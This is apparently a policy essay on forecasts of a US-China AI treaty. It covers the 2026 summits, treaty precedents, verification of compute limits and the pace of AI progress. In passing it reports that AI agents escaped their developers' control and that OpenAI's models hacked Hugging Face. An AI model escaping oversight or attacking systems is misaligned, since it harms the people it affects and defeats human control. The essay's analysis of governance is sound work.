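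Neither question specifies how strict the treaty must be. A weak agreement to monitor AI development could count, while a strict one about how armies use AI might not. A "yes" would therefore be little evidence that governments had accepted serious limits.

The forecasts should also fall as 2030 approaches, unless something makes a treaty more likely. If the yearly chance of a treaty stayed constant, two years without one would reduce the 35% for signature to about 23% by December 2026, and the 19% for joining to about 13%. A low forecast today could therefore reflect the shorter time left rather than greater pessimism.

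One part of these questions has resolved. Forecasters gave about a 1% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by the start of 2025, and they were not. The group earned 98.2 points, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.2%, on a scale where 100 is perfect and a 50% forecast earns zero. But the question was easy, because it had opened only in March 2024, when no such treaty was under negotiation.

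### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop with professional forecasters and subject experts. The participants' median forecast was a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs, the computations that produce advanced AI models.

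About 20 people took part, and only five or six answered each question on average. The organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information or further thought could easily change them. The treaty they asked about was more specific than the one in the Metaculus questions, so the forecasts of 16% and 35% do not necessarily conflict.

Some of the workshop's other forecasts were about steps that governments could take alone, and these allow a little more of the record to be checked.

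| Forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2025 (Metaculus question) | about 1% | no |
| US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 (workshop) | 8.5% | no clear statement |
| Chinese president does the same by 2025 (workshop) | 5% | no clear statement |
| Developers required to report large training runs by 2026 (workshop) | 15% | yes, in October 2023 |

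President Biden imposed the reporting requirement by executive order within months of the workshop. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the forecast would look better if it had been about whether the rule would last. Biden also did not need another government's consent, so this case is a poor guide to treaties.

One surprise among four forecasts is not evidence of bias. Even if all four probabilities were right and the events were independent, at least one of the events would happen about 27% of the time.

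The participants also expected an accident to change what was politically possible. They gave the United States a 10% chance of limiting the computing power used in training runs by 2025, but a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. Their broad definition of a moderate catastrophe included any disaster that led a leader or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern.

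### Predictions before the Washington summit

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In the days before the meeting, analysts published predictions but did not give probabilities.

- On 14 September, the title of Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continued with advice not to count them out either.
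- On 21 September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected any agreement to be narrow. Kevin Allison, one of the contributors, predicted "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, and no signed agreement that would make a meaningful breakthrough.
- On 22 September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

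The two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they did not sign a binding agreement. The result was at the top of Allison's range and also fits the other two predictions.

Allison's forecast of the hotline was good, but there was already evidence to base it on. Chinese and American teams had discussed AI before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on creating the channel at those meetings. A forecast from the start of the year would be a much better test of whether observers underestimated the two governments.

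Other contributors were more pessimistic, but their statements are harder to score. Elly Rostoum said she did not see the two countries "really collaborating" on cybersecurity. An incident channel might help with cyberattacks, but it is a matter of opinion whether setting one up counts as real collaboration. James Lewis said nobody expected big breakthroughs, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported afterwards that the summit had produced none.

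The agreement was modest. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By contrast, the notification convention that followed Chernobyl lists what a state must report. The AI channel is also much more limited than the training-run treaty the workshop had considered, so it does not resolve that forecast or either of the open Metaculus questions.

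A few days after the Trump-Xi summit, analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation on AI was unlikely soon, although modest steps might follow (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said aggressive joint action was very difficult because the United States and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition.

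### The November talks in Shenzhen

Bessent made the most specific predictions about the next meeting. On 10 November he said it would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He belonged to the government preparing the talks, so he knew more than outside analysts but also had a reason to sound positive.

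Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers the interview, cites no other evidence of the agreement.

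If a commitment isn't in writing, the two governments can later disagree about what they promised. Bessent described the military agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" made by AI and once as covering only the launch of major military operations. The broad version could restrict many weapons and command systems, while the narrow one would require little, since governments already decide for themselves whether to start a major operation.

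| Statement | When | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel | September | written statements by both governments |
| Call the technology "super intelligence" | September | White House fact sheet |
| Exchange methods for testing models | 10 November | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation |
| Draw up an action plan for US-Chinese relations as a whole | 19 November | China's official account |
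| Keep humans involved in military decisions | 20 November | Bessent's television interview |

The September commitments appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and in a Chinese foreign ministry statement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which says the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The text required the next exchange to take place by November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, including the promise of an action plan.

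The military understanding also had a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of their meeting. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action, but the evidence that China accepted it is weaker. More than a week after the talks, neither side had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

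The analysts who expected only modest steps were therefore right about both meetings. The military understanding would be a small positive surprise if a written text confirmed the broader meaning, but Bessent's remarks alone are not enough to count it as one.

### Deadlines set by campaigners and the UN

Campaigners have been far more ambitious. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, about fifteen months later. Governments have written treaties faster, including the Montreal Protocol, counted from the start of formal talks, and the landmine ban, counted from Canada's invitation. But in those cases a text was already in preparation or willing governments began drafting one almost immediately. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on AI red lines, and the American president was still arguing against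 global regulation.

The UN has a similar goal for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly supported further talks by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

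Broad support has not produced quick negotiations. Governments are mainly holding discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum whose consensus rule led supporters of a landmine ban to go elsewhere in 1996. At the end of 2025, they were still discussing what a future agreement might contain and had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. They will almost certainly miss the 2026 target, which would have required them to move as fast as the landmine ban negotiators did.

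These deadlines are poor evidence of what anyone expected. A campaigner may think a treaty has a 5% chance and still demand it within a year, because a distant deadline creates less pressure. A missed deadline shows an ambitious demand rather than a bad forecast. But anyone who treated these dates as predictions would have been much too optimistic.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already adopted a binding treaty on AI. Its negotiating committee first met in April 2022, and ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The process took about two years, a little less than the three-year median for the environmental treaties compared earlier. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

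The convention requires governments to ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party has more freedom in how it deals with private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It sets no limit on how powerful an AI system may become.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among those that signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after that. A year after it opened, no one had ratified it.

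That delay ruled out an unusually fast start. Even if five governments had ratified immediately after the first anniversary, the convention could not have entered into force before January 2026, more than 19 months after its adoption. The Paris Agreement, the Montreal Protocol and the landmine ban all took less time. The low threshold helped little because governments were slow to ratify, as they were with the convention on court choice, which needed only two ratifications.

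The convention should still make forecasters cautious about saying that governments cannot agree on AI, since more than 50 governments negotiated the binding text in about two years. But it is weak evidence about a treaty to restrain the most powerful AI systems, because it requires something much easier and does not include China.

### Maas's case that restraint is more common than it looks

Treaties are only one way to restrain a technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in his 2022 essay *Paths Untaken* that societies have held back from technologies more often than people think. Projects that governments abandoned are easier to forget than weapons that armies used, and some stay secret. People who mainly remember the technologies that spread will therefore think that restraint almost never works.

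If Maas is right, forecasts that start from this impression will be too pessimistic about AI. Some historical cases support Maas's view. Sweden explored building nuclear weapons but gave up the idea, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made. In 1995, the Vienna conference failed to strengthen the rules on landmines but banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely.

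These examples show that technology does not always spread as far as it can. But a forecaster needs to know what share of attempts at restraint succeed, and a list of abandoned technologies does not give that share because, like a list of fast treaties, it includes only the successes.

It is also hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. Armies may drop a weapon because it is expensive, unreliable or no better than what they have. Such cases are weak evidence about whether governments would give up something they badly want, and many governments expect large economic and military benefits from AI. Sweden and South Africa each decided on their own to stop their nuclear weapons programs, while an AI treaty would need rivals to accept limits together. Both countries later joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so national restraint can make an agreement easier, but forecasting a country's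 decision to stop is different from forecasting an agreement.

Maas's argument is a good reason to doubt claims that restraint is impossible. It does not show that forecasts of 16% or 20% for a US-Chinese treaty are too low, since either would already be a substantial chance.

### Too few results to establish a bias

There are too few recorded forecasts to show whether people are too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI agreements. Experts were about right on the 2026 summits, but officials had already revealed much of the plan. Workshop participants underestimated one domestic rule, while governments will probably miss both 2026 deadlines. None of the forecasts about a binding US-Chinese treaty in 2030 or later has resolved yet.

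Even the 2030 results will be only weak evidence of which forecasts were better. Suppose one group gives a treaty a 20% chance and another gives it 40%. A treaty would be only twice as likely under the second forecast as under the first, and the absence of a treaty would be only a third more likely under the first than under the second. If the correct rate were 40%, researchers would need about 35 independent questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of showing that forecasts of 20% were too low, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Questions about the same two governments are not independent, so researchers would need more than that.

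Forecasting smaller steps more often would provide evidence sooner. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. Before then, forecasters could record the probability that both governments will publish terms for the military understanding, agree on which incidents to report or begin negotiating a binding text.

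## Whether AI has the conditions that made other agreements fast

So few forecasts have resolved that the next best evidence is how closely AI resembles the earlier cases, which varies by kind of agreement. The conditions that made those agreements fast are present enough for a channel to report AI incidents, and perhaps for a ban on a particular use. They are only partly in place for shared testing standards and mostly missing for a limit on training more powerful models.

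### Few producers, with followers close behind

Very few companies can make the chips that advanced AI needs. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, described the supply chain in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes their key components, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC uses. Scher speculatively estimated that about three factories make the main processing component. CFC production was less concentrated, since DuPont, a leading producer, made less than a quarter of the world's supply.

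AI developers are concentrated too, mostly in the United States and China, but followers are close behind the leaders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Chinese companies also release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Once thousands of people have copied a model, governments cannot recall it the way they could shut a CFC factory.

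Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The paper's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. At the estimated rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it unmonitored. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

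### No substitute for the most capable systems

A government that gave up more capable AI would lose the benefits it hoped for, such as faster research or better weapons, whereas companies that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars, which would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

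Far more money is also at stake in AI than there was in CFCs. Scher put the CFC market at around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, compared with a stock market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia alone in 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. Scher roughly estimated that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

Substitutes matter less for a narrow ban. A government that agreed not to use AI to make biological weapons would give up only a new way of doing something that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids.

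### Military value and disagreement about the harm

Many armies could give up landmines because their officers thought the weapons had limited value. Political leaders expect much more from AI. In July 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). A president who believes this will see a limit on AI training as giving up a chance to win.

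Supporters of a limit reply that a superintelligence nobody can control would be useless as a weapon, because it would endanger its owner too. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. But this argument will persuade only governments that already accept the danger. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone, whereas the risk from a future superintelligence is a matter of judgement. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to stop.

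Americans are uneasy about AI for many different reasons. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Their worries may include jobs, electricity use, inequality and cyberattacks, and a treaty that addressed one of these might do nothing about the others.

Agreement is easiest on cyberattacks, because governments can already see the damage. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) argued in May that Chinese models would soon match American ones at finding software vulnerabilities, and that a model from either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. That summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

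### What inspectors could check

The largest training runs are hard to hide. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much electricity as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher was confident that inspectors could find such sites but unsure about small ones. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

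Inspectors would also have to establish what the chips were doing. Researchers are working on three methods, all at an early stage:

- Chips could report on their own work, though a government that owned them might tamper with them.
- Slow connections between groups of chips would hamper large training runs while still allowing people to use existing models.
- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the computations to check that the owner had described them truthfully.

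A ban on research would be even harder to check. Checking would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and Scher called this one of the plan's weak points.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) is more optimistic and argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development. But secrecy has limited what even a friendly inspection could publish. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers. Inspectors from a rival government would want to see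 the same evidence, and the company's own government would have more reason to refuse.

The chemical weapons negotiators faced a similar problem and solved it by letting hosts cover sensitive equipment during inspections, but working out the rules took years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how governments can share information and build confidence instead when inspections are impossible. This may be enough for an incident channel, but it would be a weak basis for a training limit because each side could gain a great deal by cheating.

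### Support from companies and governments

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who head two leading AI companies, asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. The American CFC industry had similarly accepted international controls a year before the Montreal Protocol. Self-interest may have played a part both times. DuPont hoped to sell replacements for CFCs, and Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want. But a training limit, unlike the CFC controls, would stop companies from building their next product.

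Other companies want something different. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When his company was under attack, safeguards prevented closed American models from helping, so his staff used an open Chinese model. American companies have accepted a voluntary accord with the White House, but the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

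Several governments are willing to lead. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. In July China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries. Canada could lead a landmine ban without the major powers, but a limit on AI training would achieve little without the United States and China. If both wanted a limit, they could settle the terms quickly, as the three countries that negotiated the partial test ban did, but either could also block it.

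For now, neither the United States nor China is asking for an AI agreement. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. A few American sceptics have become more open to one. Jeremie Harris, an analyst known for his hard line on China, said in July that a treaty might have to be "on the table", according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*.

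### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement | Closest historical case | What it mainly needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | nuclear accident notification, 1986 | a list of incidents to report | agreed in outline |
| Ban on one use | blinding laser ban, 1995 | low military value and a clear definition | non-binding US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons |
| Shared testing standards | tanker standards under MARPOL | reliable tests and large markets that require them | many governments in favour, but tests unreliable |
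| Limit on training | Chemical Weapons Convention | intrusive inspections and agreement on the harm | neither leading power in favour |

An **incident channel** is the least demanding kind of agreement, but AI lacks two advantages that helped after Chernobyl. The IAEA already existed and had guidelines ready, and governments gained little by hiding radiation that their neighbours could detect. Governments might gain more by hiding an AI incident, because reporting it could reveal their systems' capabilities or weaknesses in their defences. A promise to report may therefore be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear accidents.

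Amodei proposed starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways to verify commitments and a global alert system. Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. That ban left armies free to use lasers for other purposes. A ban on AI-made biological weapons could be quick, but it would be shallow because it would likewise leave most uses of AI untouched.

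The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is similarly narrow. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the US and China had achieved even less on every other shared problem in the previous 15 years, but they joined the Paris Agreement together during that time.

Testing standards could spread without every government's consent. Ports could turn away oil tankers that lacked the right equipment, and the EU and its partners could similarly bar companies from selling untested AI models. An inspector can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, but AI tests are much less reliable, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains. Changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's score, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as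 safe. Governments would also struggle to stop people from downloading untested open models.

A limit on AI training would resemble the chemical weapons ban because inspectors would have to enter private companies and check materials with many peaceful uses. The talks on that ban took another five years after the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections, so even if the American and Chinese governments suddenly came to support a limit, a treaty might not follow quickly.

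### MIRI's treaty and Leicht's objections

Scher and colleagues have drafted such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition, control its executive council and check each other's compliance. Members would restrict exports of AI chips to outsiders and impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt that country's projects by other means.

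The treaty would set a strict limit on computation, about a quarter of what was used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, so even supporters of a treaty would have much to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They think leaders would act if they understood that the risk of extinction was even 10%, and that other countries would follow the two superpowers. Until then, governments could begin with transparency and take on stricter duties in stages.

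Leicht doubts that better treaty design can solve the problem, because no major power has a reason to accept terms that the others could also accept. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries. Inspections would also expose secrets that both powers guard closely. Governments would change their minds about AI during the talks, too. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as technical market regulation and almost failed once politicians saw AI as a matter of economic policy and security.

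He expects narrow agreements made in a crisis, such as the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting would make the task harder. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control both its use and the training of new models. By then there would also be more chips to find, and perhaps secret data centres.

This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not address Leicht's point about motives. Leicht wants experts to prepare short, separate measures that leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting. Scher and colleagues also want proposals ready in advance. They disagree with Leicht mainly about whether a crisis would come in time.

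The agreements of 2026 fit Leicht's prediction better. After several AI incidents, the United States and China set up a narrow channel but did not restrict AI development. But governments can join an AI safety agreement for other reasons, just as Russia reportedly ratified the Kyoto Protocol in return for support on trade. Mallaby's proposal, which appears in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, would end American chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue groups. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But ending the controls would give China more of the chips that inspectors would later have to track.

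*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Governments that disagree about the danger today could still agree on what evidence would change their minds. Verification would remain a problem, because they would need inspectors to confirm that a warning sign had appeared.

### What an AI disaster might change

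A disaster could make governments agree on the harm, but the kind of disaster would affect what they agreed to do. If terrorists used an open model to design a pathogen, governments would probably focus on misuse and on who could get such models. The United States and China could accept rules on misuse and access without slowing their own research. An accident in which a company lost control of its newest model would be a stronger argument for limiting training.

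Some disasters could make agreement less likely. A successful AI-assisted military attack might convince each government that falling behind would be too dangerous. Suspicion could have the same effect if nobody could tell who had caused a disaster.

A shock would also leave the technical problems unsolved. The partial test ban came quickly in part because it needed no inspections, and an AI disaster might produce a quick agreement on whatever governments could already check. Leicht warns that leaders negotiating in a hurry can agree to bad terms, citing the Treaty of Versailles.

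### Fourteen months and four doublings

AI may also change faster than governments can negotiate. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

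The landmine ban took 14 months from Canada's invitation to signature. The best public AI models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 3.9 times in 14 months, a roughly fifteenfold increase to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

| Treaty stage | Months | Doublings | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification, mandate to adoption | 4 | 1.1 | 2 times |
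| Montreal Protocol, first talks to adoption | 9½ | 2.6 | 6 times |
| Landmine ban, invitation to signature | 14 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| Landmine ban, invitation to entry into force | 29 | 8.1 | about 270 times |
| Typical environmental treaty, mandate to adoption | 36 | 10 | about 1,000 times |

The larger figures are extrapolated from the current rate, which may not continue. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow only fourfold in 14 months.

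Progress could also speed up. METR estimates that AI capabilities are now improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even a treaty as quick as the landmine ban would then come too late to prevent it.

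The doubling time of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, though the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. What a doubling means in practice is less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

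Real work is also messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A fifteenfold increase in the time horizon therefore does not mean that AI would be fifteen times as useful or dangerous.

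It does mean that AI systems could change greatly between the start of talks and the signing of a treaty. Fixed limits on computing power would become outdated fastest. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 3.6 in 14 months. A cap of 10^24 operations would then allow a model almost as capable as one that needed 3.6 × 10^24 when the talks began. A ban on making biological weapons with AI would not become outdated in this way.

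Governments could deal with this by making limits easy to change, as they did with adjustments to the Montreal Protocol. One proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have members reconsider the computing limit at least once a year, while other researchers suggest every couple of months.

Rapid progress also affects how easily a country should be able to leave an agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest that anyone has built a leading AI data centre so far is about four months. A country could then withdraw in time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. The other members would have only about one doubling's warning before the withdrawing country resumed training.
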